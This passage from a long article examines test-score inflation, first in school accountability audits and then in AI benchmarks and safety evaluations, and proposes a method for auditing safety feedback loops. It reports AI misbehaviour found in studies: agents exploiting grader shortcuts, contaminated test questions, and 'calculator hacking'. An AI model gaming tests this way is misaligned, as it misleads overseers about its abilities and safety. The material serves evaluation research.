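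The audit items worked in many trials even though the design was strongly biased towards finding no effect, but other trials found none. A null result could mean that there was little inflation to detect or that the items didn't avoid the shortcuts pupils had learned. Where inflation has been documented, the second explanation is a serious possibility. Researchers therefore need to test an audit item before they treat a small gap as reassuring.

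Audits also face a political obstacle. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone involved in the American system wants scores to rise, and an audit can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They conclude that audits require either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the gains.

### Disputes about the cause

Critics accept that scores on different tests diverge but disagree about why. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, asks why anyone should expect two independently developed tests to produce the same result. Curricula and textbooks change, so a district might reasonably teach different mathematics in 1990 than in 1986.

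This is a good objection to the historical comparison on Test C, but it is weaker against the alternate form, which matched the content of Test B and the district's own curriculum. It is also less convincing for Texas, because NAEP reflects a national consensus about what pupils should learn, and Klein and colleagues question how different reading and mathematics in one state could be from those elsewhere.

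The objection is strongest in Chicago. Jacob notes that the ITBS contained more plain computation, while the IGAP emphasized problem-solving more. In his summary for Education Next, he argues that a gain can be meaningful even if it doesn't carry over to another test, since learning to add fractions, for example, is useful in itself. He could make this narrower claim because he had analyzed individual test items. Total scores alone would not have justified it.

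Motivation is another possible explanation. Klein and colleagues point out that consistently low effort on NAEP wouldn't distort the trend, but effort can change. In Chicago, pupils probably tried harder on the ITBS once it determined whether they moved up a grade, and may have tried less on the IGAP once their teachers stopped caring about it. The scores would then diverge even if the tests were identical. The 1991 study provides better evidence because it used a parallel form to measure the effect of removing the consequences while keeping the test's design the same.

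Phelps blames lax security for the score inflation. His argument begins with John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who reported in 1987 that every state claimed to be above the national average on elementary school tests. Commentators named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Schools often gave these tests themselves, could see the questions beforehand and used the same version for years. Nearly all the tests had no formal consequences for pupils or teachers, so Phelps argues that high stakes can't have caused the inflation.

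To test this, Phelps estimated inflation by comparing each state's reported scores with its NAEP results. In an analysis of 20 states, those with a high-stakes testing programme had about 6.5 percentage points less inflation than the others, after he adjusted for general achievement, security and whether the state changed its questions. The difference could easily be due to chance. The scores also came mostly from low-stakes tests that those states used alongside their high-stakes ones, so they are weak evidence of how much inflation there was on the high-stakes tests.

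The analysis doesn't support the security explanation either. Tighter security had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of more inflation. Phelps acknowledges that this was a poor test, since states with several tests could choose which one's security to describe. The strongest predictor of inflation was low achievement on NAEP, but part of that relationship is built into the measure. Phelps used NAEP results to calculate inflation, so a state with an unusually low NAEP result would automatically appear to have more of it.

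The 1991 study tested more directly whether cheating had raised scores. The researchers themselves gave pupils a parallel form of Test B. If teachers had leaked the answers to Test B, allowed extra time or corrected pupils' papers, scores should have fallen on the parallel form, but scores barely changed. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils while outsiders gave NAEP, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of poor security from those of coaching. For Chicago, Jacob cites an estimate that increased cheating explained only an extremely small part of the gains.

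Phelps also doubts that coaching raises scores enough to explain large gaps. He cites a review in which courses for the SAT, another college entrance test, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. This is good evidence that short courses have small effects, but weaker evidence about schools, which can adjust their teaching to a test for years and drop untested material.

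The American accountancy exam offers evidence from outside schools. Neal reports that the pass rate for its section on regulation rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while its content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011, the examiners changed the computer format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth before partly recovering the next year. Neal attributes the drop to preparation companies, which had taught candidates to handle the old format and then had to adapt. Some strong candidates may also have hurried to take the exam before the change, which would have made the 2011 group weaker.

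Phelps is right about several limitations of the 1991 study. Koretz and colleagues named neither the district nor the tests, so nobody can repeat the study, and they never said exactly what was at stake. They also presented the results as preliminary. But the same kind of divergence appeared in Texas and Chicago, where the consequences attached to the tests are known. Poor security may well have inflated many of the scores Cannell collected, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the 1991 study.

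### Real gains under pressure

Some gains also appeared on independent tests. In Texas, fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than they did nationally. Scores on the state test rose even more, so the gains on that test probably reflected both real improvement and inflation. Klein and colleagues caution that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities and holding more pupils back, which may have raised its NAEP results somewhat. The state test was also not fully in place for part of this period.

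Phelps cites other comparisons between states. Winfield (1990) found that eighth-graders in schools with minimum-competency tests scored higher on NAEP reading, by 0.29 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.38 for black pupils, but found no advantage in fourth grade. Fredericksen (1994) found that nine-year-olds in states with high-stakes testing gained about 8 additional points on NAEP's 500-point scale between 1978 and 1986. Both studies used an independent test, so coaching for the state test is unlikely to explain the results. However, states that adopt such tests may differ from the others in ways the studies didn't capture.

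In Chicago, the schools with the lowest previous achievement improved in problem-solving and data analysis as well as in computation. Education Next reports that higher-achieving schools made little or no progress in those two areas. If the weakest schools had only drilled the easiest material, their gains should have been the narrowest. Science and social studies scores also rose after the policy began, although the gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. Schools seem to have shifted effort towards the tested subjects without causing scores in the others to fall.

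None of these comparisons includes how pupils did in later education or work. Those outcomes would be a check that doesn't depend on choosing the right audit test, although they take years to appear and many other things affect them.

### Neal's case for two separate tests

Making the whole operational test unpredictable could reduce inflation if predictable questions cause it, but Koretz and Béguin consider this impractical because of the cost and the loss of comparability between years. Neal agrees that a single test can't serve both purposes, but concludes that schools need two tests.

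His argument starts with the problem of comparing scores from two years. Suppose pupils take an entirely new test in 2011 and another in 2012. If scores rise, the pupils may know more or the second test may be easier, and nobody can tell which from the results. Test developers therefore need some questions of known difficulty, so they repeat old questions or try out new ones in advance. They also want the repeated questions to be a small version of the whole test, which makes old tests excellent coaching material.

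Neal would use an ordinary low-stakes test to measure what pupils know and how that changes. A second test would provide incentives for teachers. It would never repeat questions, and its formats would vary as much as possible. Nobody could use it to compare years, but Neal argues that this isn't necessary. Schools would group pupils who started at a similar level, then rank them by their results at the end of the year. If a teacher's three pupils did better than 50%, 60% and 70% of comparable pupils, her average would be 60%. Making the test harder or easier for everyone would leave the rankings largely intact.

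He compares this with two ways of setting university exams. A professor who reuses old questions can mark consistently, but students will study the old papers. Writing new questions in new formats every year gives students a better reason to learn the subject, though the professor may have to grade them relative to one another.

The unpredictable test would probably measure individual pupils less reliably. Neal expects this to matter less when rating teachers, because random errors partly cancel out across many pupils. Rankings can't show whether teaching as a whole has improved, since the average rank stays the same even if every pupil learns more, so the low-stakes test would have to measure that.

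Coaching matters more for an accountability test than for an exam that only selects applicants. If everyone applying to graduate school learns the same tricks, the exam may still rank them well, and each applicant has to learn them only once. But an accountability test is supposed to improve teaching, so lessons spent on tricks defeat its purpose even if the rankings remain accurate.

The economic argument is strong, but Neal presents the two-test system as a direction for research, not as a method already proven in schools. Teachers might still find patterns in questions meant to be unpredictable. The measurement test would also stay sound only if nobody rewarded schools for its results. Cannell's tests illustrate this risk, because most had no formal consequences, yet publicity alone gave school officials a reason to want higher scores.

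## What alternate forms reveal about AI test scores

AI researchers can run audits that schools can't. They can put one question to a model in ten wordings, test every saved version of it on the same day, and have several judges score the same answers. They can therefore change one part of a test at a time, which makes it easier to tell what kind of inflation explains a drop in score.

| What the check changes | Inflation it can expose | Inflation it can miss |
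|---|---|---|
| The questions, with the same design and scorer | Memorised questions, and changes that suited the old questions by luck | Coaching for the test's style, neglected parts of the target, scorer errors |
| The wording of the same questions | Reliance on particular words or phrases | Memorised answers that work in any wording, neglected parts of the target, scorer errors |
| The format, such as a conversation instead of a single prompt | Coaching for the old format | Neglect of anything both formats omit, scorer errors |
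| The judge, with the same answers | Errors peculiar to the original judge | Errors that both judges share, questions that are too narrow |
| The kind of evidence, such as records of real use | Neglect of situations the test omits, good behaviour that appears only in tests | Rare harms, harms that leave no record, errors by whoever grades the record |

New questions with the same design and scorer make a parallel form, which is the kind of check that failed to detect the inflation in the 1991 school study. The other four are alternate forms. As with audit items in schools, a gap that grows as scores rise is better evidence of inflation than a gap measured once.

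### New questions of the same design

For years, researchers developed image classifiers using the same public test images, so the reported progress might have come from fitting those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new images for two of these tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one test and by 11 to 14 on the other. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and each point of progress on the old images went with more than one point on the new. If the progress had come from fitting the old images, each point should have gone with less than one point on the new. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

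*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one set of test cases during a competition, and a hidden set decides the final result. The two scores were usually close, so repeated use of the visible set had inflated scores only slightly, at least where entrants got limited feedback.

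Language models add another risk, because their training data may include the test questions. GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set that matched it in style and difficulty. As summarised in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems for some model families and almost the same for others.

Some safety tests now include a parallel form from the start. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes one such test, the industry consortium's AILuminate benchmark. Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. MLCommons lists 12,000 prompts per language for each test.

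Because both halves come from the same pool, they should be about equally difficult. If a system does clearly better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. Matching scores don't rule out coaching for the style of the prompts or for the automatic evaluator, since both halves share them. *AILuminate* (2025) also notes that the benchmark uses single prompts, none from real users, and doesn't test long conversations.

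Hidden questions can leak when testers send them to a developer's servers, where the developer can record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to keep the questions from the developer. This secrecy guards against memorisation, but it does not make a narrow test any broader.

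### What a paraphrase audit can detect

It is hard to write new problems of exactly the right difficulty, so many audits reword the old ones. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models in this way, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They drew 200 problems from GSM8K, and a language model wrote two new versions of each, with different names and sentences but the same numbers, reasoning and answer. For each problem, they calculated

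D = result on the public wording − average result on the two rewordings,

where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that solves the public version but only one of the rewordings has D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A positive average doesn't prove that the model saw the questions in training, because rewording can make a problem harder. If τ is the effect of earlier exposure and *b* the ordinary effect of rewording, then

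average D = τ + *b*.

The ordinary effect of rewording can be large. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that models with no deliberate exposure scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings. To estimate *b* for GSM8K, Opoku and Banahene created 60 problems that had never been public and reworded them under the same rules. They assumed that the effect on GSM8K was within two points of the effect on these control problems. They would report an exposure effect only if the advantage was clearly different from zero both before and after this correction.

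None of the five models met that standard. The advantage of the public wording ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points. A length limit had cut off many answers, including 40.7% of one model's, but raising the limit did not change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the public problems rose from 71% to 93%, while the advantage of the public wording stayed within one point of zero.

Because the control set was small, the rule detected a true ten-point advantage in only 5% of simulated GSM8K audits, whereas the uncorrected measurement detected it in 96%. The uncorrected results make an advantage much above ten points unlikely for any of the five models, but they can't separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

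Opoku and Banahene then ran the audit on models they had contaminated on purpose. They trained four small models on the public wording of 100 of the problems and left out the other 100. To remove the general effects of extra training, they subtracted the change on the omitted problems from the change on the leaked ones. The table gives the average over four training runs per model, in percentage points.

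| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Difference visible to the audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, a leak that raised scores by 25 points appeared as an advantage of only 6, because about 76% of the effect carried over to paraphrases the models had never seen (95% interval: 50% to 113%). That share may differ for larger models and accidental leaks. OLMo's figures also partly reflect forgetting. In one run, its accuracy on the problems left out of the leak fell by 34 points, and training on the leaked problems protected them from this loss.

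The gain from a leak therefore has two parts:

**total gain = gain tied to the wording + gain that carries over to rewordings**

A paraphrase audit limits only the part of a score gain that depends on the test's wording. Suppose an audit shows that this part is at most 5 points. If half of the total gain carries over to the paraphrased version, the total could be as high as 10 points. If 76% carries over, it could be about 21 points, and if all of it carries over, the audit sets no limit on the total.

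On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the audit missed the leak. The rewordings changed the questions but kept the answer options, so a memorised answer still worked. Leaking the questions and answers raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the public wording and 51 points on the rewordings. When the researchers reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained. The same training without the leak produced differences of at most two points, so the extra training alone can't explain these gains.

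Newly written questions can reveal leaks that reworded questions miss. Xiao and Cheng reanalysed results from 74 models that other researchers had trained with known kinds of exposure to test material. Some of these models had trained on paraphrases of the test questions. Comparing their scores on the original questions and the paraphrases did not reveal this leak, because they scored lower on the originals. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions showed a gap of 33 points.

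A safety loop could create the same blind spot. If it trains a model to refuse one particular request in any wording, the model will score very well on rewordings of that request but might still answer a new request for something equally dangerous.

### When a test is easier for some systems

Researchers can also look for suspicious results without rewriting any questions. A question shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. For example, if two groups of models do equally well on everything else, but one averages 80% on a test and the other 60%, something besides general ability must be affecting those scores. The higher-scoring group may have seen leaked questions, or may just have had more training on the subject.

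Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks in order to estimate how quickly AI has become cheaper at a given level of capability. The model behind the estimate is

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a*(θ − *d*) + error,

where *s* is a system's score as a proportion and θ its overall capability. The benchmark has a difficulty *d*, and *a* measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. If a benchmark works the same way for everyone, the same *a* and *d* should fit old and new systems alike. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test worked differently for systems released in different years, even after an adjustment for scores near the maximum.

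This pattern is consistent with leaked questions, but systems from different years also differ in many other ways, so release dates are a poor substitute for knowing what a system trained on. Zhu had planned to compare systems released before and after each benchmark appeared, but could not because seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly all the systems. Xiao and Cheng had similar trouble with release dates. On GSM8K, the apparent effect of exposure changed from positive to negative depending on how they averaged the questions.

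When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of 496 systems hardly changed (correlation 0.998). But the estimated rate of price decline fell by about half under two of three ways of handling measurement error. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Rankings can stay the same while the gaps between systems' scores change. Scores of 50, 60 and 70 put three systems in the same order as scores of 50, 52 and 54, but the gap between worst and best is 20 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Xiao and Cheng found almost the same ranking of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but much less so for a team that wants to know how far a feedback loop has improved its system, because that depends on the size of the gap between scores.

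### Safety requests in other words and settings

Many safety tests use harmful requests that are blunter than those people would write in practice. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) put the same 647 requests to Gemma-4-31B in three wordings. The model answered 52.6% of them in the most indirect wording, 11.0% in the middle one and 1.9% in the bluntest. Indirect wording could also make a request milder, so the researchers graded each answer against the original request. For 86% of the requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one, two graders both found at least one harmful answer.

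Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found the same dependence on overtly alarming words across three safety datasets and ten models. They also found that over 45% of the 520 requests in one widely used dataset were nearly identical to another request. A test this repetitive covers fewer dangers than its length suggests, and the usual error margins overstate how precise its results are.

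These experiments show that testing with blunt requests makes a model look safer than it is, but they do not show that any particular rise in score is inflated. To check that, a team would have to test the model with both blunt and indirect requests, before and after the feedback loop. If the model then refuses more of the blunt requests but about as many indirect ones as before, it has probably become more sensitive to alarming words and little better at recognising danger.

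Changing the setting can have a similar effect. Fairness tests usually state which group a person belongs to. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared this format with one in which models had to infer the group from indirect clues, and found that the usual format made models look fairer than they were. The gap was nearly the same when the researchers counted only correct inferences, so wrong inferences didn't explain it. The gap also varied between models and groups, so subtracting a constant from the usual scores wouldn't correct them.

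### Changing the scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scorer from the effect of the prompts. They ran the prompts from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models, saved the answers, and had each benchmark's scorer rate all of them. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% unsafe.

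Changing the scorer generally moved a model's results more than changing the prompts did, with typical standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks throughout, but one mid-ranked model, adapted for finance, moved across nine places.

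They also applied a method that Donald Campbell, known for Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, their privacy rankings of models should agree with each other more closely than either benchmark's privacy ranking agrees with its own fraud ranking. This pattern appeared in only four of ten harm categories. Concrete harms such as fraud did relatively well, but privacy and hate did not. When two scorers disagree about privacy, they may be measuring different things, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which one measures privacy harms better.

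The judge's instructions have to stay fixed in such comparisons. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found that rewording the instructions changed the measured share of harmful answers by 10.8 points on average.

Scorers can also disagree because of a programming error. VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots, gives each model a safety cost, and a lower cost is supposed to mean safer behaviour. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) compared two versions of the leaderboard's scoring program.

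To test the older version, Jiang kept the robot still, but the program reported that teapots had fallen over in 87% of trials. In another set of tasks, it reported a fall in all 1,950 trials. The program was comparing the objects with the wrong starting positions. It also penalized falls only when the robot completed its task, so models that completed more tasks got worse safety scores.

Jiang then used both versions to score exactly the same runs of two models on one set of tasks.

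| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Safety cost, older scorer | 6.36 | 3.92 |
| Safety cost, newer scorer | 1.08 | 15.30 |

SmolVLA ranks as safer under the older version and π₀ ranks as safer under the newer one, although neither robot's behavior changed. Without the penalty for falls, the two robots' costs under the older version are almost equal.

The newer version reported no falls in 5,720 checks with a motionless robot, but this doesn't establish that its ranking is correct. Nearly all of the difference it found between the two models came from failed runs, in which SmolVLA touched obstacles more. In successful runs, the two models scored about the same. Much of the contact was real, and obstacles often moved, but the newer score still depends heavily on how often a model fails, just as the older one depended on how often it succeeded. Jiang regards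 neither ranking as a validated measure of safety.

The motionless robot exposed the error because a robot that doesn't move can't knock anything over. Comparing the two versions alone would have shown only that they disagreed. Most published results also don't reflect the correction, since 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries have figures consistent with the older version.

### Records of work and behaviour in use

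An agent's logs can show how it earned a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. It classed a score as misleading only if the records showed that an unintended shortcut was available, the agent used it, and the grader credited the result. In one task, an agent received full marks for a sorting method identical to a published solution, and its log contained no sign of an independent search. On one science benchmark, the audit found evidence of shortcuts in 67% of the logs.

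If researchers can run the same task without the shortcut, they can measure the inflation directly:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it.

A log audit can catch shortcuts that would also work on new questions, but only if they leave a trace in the logs. Shao and colleagues also relied on a language model to interpret the logs, although they checked its citations against the records.

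Behaviour in real use is closer to the target than any prepared test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined how well two kinds of test predicted this behaviour in OpenAI's models. One used difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other used the openings of ordinary conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. After release, the researchers measured how often the new model misbehaved with real users.

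For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The simulated conversations were right 92% of the time on the same categories. Difficult prompts remain useful for finding rare and serious failures, but a better score on them was poor evidence that users would see fewer problems.

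The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model makes superficial use of a search tool as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools.

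Public conversations can help outside researchers who don't have access to a company's private ones. OpenAI found that a simulation based on public chats reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. In separate work on long-running agents, OpenAI built tests from real incidents and reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders to rate the simulated and the real conversations. If those graders miss a kind of harm in both, the predictions can match the measured rates perfectly even though neither includes that harm.

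## Designing an audit for a safety feedback loop

A team can combine these methods into one audit of its own loop. It tests the system before and after the loop on several measures of the same target, only one of which the loop has used, and compares how much each score rose. The table shows which steps researchers have tested on AI systems and which are inferred from education.

| Step | Basis |
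|---|---|
| 1. State the target | Inferred from education |
| 2. List the scorer's predictable patterns and omissions | Patterns: tested on AI judges. Omissions: inferred from education |
| 3. Write a parallel form and at least one alternate form | Tested on AI systems |
| 4. Add harmless requests | Tested on AI systems |
| 5. Freeze the systems from before and after the loop | Tested on AI systems |
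| 6. Include a system told only to revise | Tested on AI systems that revise answers, not on prompt loops |
| 7. Test every system on every form | Tested on AI systems |
| 8. Compare the gains | Comparing trends: tested on AI systems. Transfer ratio: inferred from education |

None of the studies above ran all eight steps on a safety loop, so the procedure as a whole is still a proposal.

### The steps in detail

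The first step is to define what the score is meant to measure, which an expert panel once got wrong. Shortly after the No Child Left Behind Act expanded test-based accountability in American schools, the panel considered how NAEP could check the states' results. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests might differ in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the test with what it was meant to measure. Pupils should be able to do mathematics in more than one format, so a gain that shrinks when the format changes is a reason to doubt the score.

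A safety team can avoid this mistake by describing the target without mentioning the scorer. It might write that the system should withhold instructions for serious harm however users word the request, and should answer harmless questions on the same subjects. Before seeing any results, the team should also record how much lost usefulness it would accept, because afterwards it could easily choose a standard that its results meet. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before their experiments on judges, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set.

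For the second step, Koretz and Béguin recommend comparing several versions of a test and reading the scoring guide and the preparation books. This makes repeated patterns fairly easy to spot, but omissions are harder because one has to keep the whole target in mind. A feedback loop's history can replace the preparation books, since it contains the revisions the loop kept and often the scorer's reasons. Ideally, each audit question has a partner in the operational test. If the operational question is a blunt request for something dangerous, the audit question might lead up to something equally dangerous over several turns of conversation.

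AI teams that save the starting system can avoid the schools' choice between writing audit items early and adding them later. They can study what the loop exploited, write the items afterwards, and still test the starting system on them.

The alternate form should preferably change the scorer as well as the style and format. The harmless requests, such as questions about safe doses or household chemicals, should be close to the dangerous ones. Raters should check whether the answers are useful, because a polite answer without any information doesn't help the user, even though it isn't a refusal.

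Freezing a system means saving its weights, instructions, tools and settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would turn down power and resources it didn't need. With reasoning on, it turned them down 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference that chance could explain. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. An audit that used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change, so a team should test every setting that users may encounter. Kaplan also found that an unchanged model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a reason to run all the systems on the same instance.

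An audit should keep results for different parts of the target separate. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the behaviours clearly had.

The control system goes through the same number of revisions without the scorer's feedback. This is simple when the loop revises answers. When the loop edits prompts, the nearest equivalent is an optimiser that makes the same number of edits without seeing any scores. When the loop trains the model, Kaplan's comparison is a good example to follow. He measured the effect of training on harmful advice by comparing the result with a copy trained on the same amount of correct advice, because any further training can change how often a model refuses.

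Before relying on the audit, a team should check that it reports no change when a system is unchanged and that it detects a known fault. For the first check, Kaplan sampled each system's answers twice and compared the two sets. On one group of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. For the second, a team could build a system that adds a useless warning phrase to every answer, confirm that its operational score rises, and see whether the audit detects the inflation.

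An audit also needs a check that the planted fault worked. Opoku and Banahene tried to leak multiple-choice questions to a model by training it on records that ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A". Their scoring program ignored letters and compared the text of the options, so accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The training statistics looked normal, and only a check they had set in advance showed that the leak had failed. Without that check, they might have blamed the audit for missing a gain that didn't exist.

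### A worked example

In this invented example, every form has 400 prompts, and the alternate form differs from the operational test in both style and scorer. The table gives the percentage of answers that pass or, for harmless requests, the percentage that are useful. It omits two of the control's results to keep the example short.

| Test | Before the loop | After the loop | Told only to revise |
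|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operational test | 60 | 90 | 66 |
| Parallel form | 60 | 88 | – |
| Alternate form | 58 | 66 | 63 |
| Harmless requests | 92 | 85 | – |

The loop raised the operational score by 30 points, the parallel form by 28 and the alternate form by 8. The 30-point rise therefore has three parts:

- 30 − 28 = 2 points are specific to the operational questions. The loop may have memorised them or kept changes that happened to suit them.
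- 28 − 8 = 20 points depend on something that the operational test and the parallel form share, either their style or their scorer.
- 8 points transfer to the alternate form.

The transfer ratio is the gain on the alternate form divided by the gain on the operational test:

transfer ratio = 8 / 30 = 0.27.

For white pupils' reading scores in Texas, the same ratio was about 0.4. The ratio estimates the real share of a rise only if the alternate form measures the target well.

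The team can separate the effect of question style from that of the scorer without collecting new answers, by having the alternate form's scorer rate the saved answers to the parallel form. If those ratings rise by 12 points instead of 28, then 16 points of the 20-point gap come from the original scorer and 4 from the style of the questions.

#### How certain the result is

A pass rate *p* measured on *n* prompts has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The difference between the operational and alternate gains is 22 points and involves four pass rates. If the four samples are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error is

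√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 400] = 0.045,

or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval is 22 ± 1.96 × 4.5, which is about 13 to 31 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

The smaller numbers are much less certain. The 8-point gain on the alternate form has an interval of about 1 to 15 points, and the transfer ratio could be from about 0.04 to 0.5. The 2 points specific to the operational questions could easily be zero.

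Both systems answer the same prompts, so the samples aren't independent. The team can get a more precise result by counting how many prompts changed from fail to pass and how many from pass to fail. If 12% of the alternate prompts improved and 4% got worse, the standard error of the 8-point gain falls from 3.4 to 2.0 points. If the figures on the operational test are 32% and 2%, the interval for the 22-point difference between the two gains narrows to about 16 to 28 points.

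Rewording the same requests has the opposite effect. If *m* wordings of a request have results that correlate by ρ, they provide only as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. If the 400 prompts are really 100 requests in four wordings and ρ is 0.5, each form is worth only 160 prompts. The interval calculated without pairing then widens to about 8 to 36 points. Kaplan therefore resamples whole groups of paraphrases when he calculates his intervals.

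The smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or about 12.5 points here. Detecting a 5-point difference in gains that reliably would take about 2,500 prompts per form without pairing. Small sets can be nearly useless for detecting such differences. With Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, a test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates these calculations and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a team that compares many systems on many forms will find some differences by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a single statistical model for more than two systems that answer the same questions.

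#### What the system gave up

Useful answers to harmless requests fell by 7 points, with an interval of about 3 to 11, so the loss is probably real. Whether it outweighs the 8-point gain in safety depends partly on how many requests of each kind users send. Suppose they send 50 borderline but harmless requests for every harmful one. For every 100 harmful requests, the system now gives 8 fewer unsafe answers. It also gives 350 fewer useful answers to the 5,000 harmless requests, or about 44 for each unsafe answer prevented. This could be worthwhile if the unsafe answers would help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they are only rude.

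#### What the control adds

The system told only to revise gained 6 points on the operational test and 5 on the alternate form. Subtracting these from the loop's gains leaves the part that the scorer's feedback added:

- Operational test: 30 − 6 = 24 points
- Alternate form: 8 − 5 = 3 points

Revising alone produced 5 of the 8 points of transferable gain. Without the control, the team might credit the scorer with all 8. Only an eighth of the gain from the scorer's feedback transferred, compared with 5 of the 6 points gained from revising alone.

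The interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −4 to 10, so the feedback may have helped somewhat or not at all. For the 24 points, it runs from about 18 to 30, so the scorer's feedback clearly raised the score, but the evidence that it made the system safer is weak. The team would have good reason to try simple revision first, because it takes fewer resources and avoids fitting the system to the scorer. The team should also give the control the harmless requests, because otherwise it can't tell whether the feedback caused the 7-point loss.

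### Unequal difficulty and ceilings

Comparing gains only approximately cancels out a fixed difference in difficulty between forms, because a percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Raising the pass rate from 60% to 90% multiplies the odds of passing by six, from 1.5 to 9. If an alternate form starts at 90%, the same sixfold increase raises its pass rate to only 98%. The gains would be 30 and 8 points, giving a transfer ratio of 0.27, the same as in the worked example, even though the entire improvement had transferred.

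The worked example avoids this problem because the forms start at 60% and 58%. If the whole improvement had transferred, the alternate form would have reached about 89% instead of 66%.

A team can match the forms by testing a large pool of prompts and keeping those of suitable difficulty, which means writing many prompts it won't use. It should test the prompts on a system other than the starting one, because the starting system fails some prompts by chance. If a form were made of prompts that system had failed, its score would rise on the second attempt even if nothing had changed.

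Another remedy, borrowed from the school audits, is to give both forms to systems that never went through the loop. Opoku and Banahene used private control questions for a similar purpose, but such comparisons can require many problems. With 200 public and 200 control problems, their strict rule would have detected a ten-point advantage only 13% of the time, rising to 58% with 800 public problems.

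A team can avoid a ceiling effect by writing harder prompts or by having raters grade the severity of each failure instead of marking each response pass or fail. Harder prompts take more expertise to write, and severity ratings require a more detailed rubric and more rater training.

### Errors that judges share

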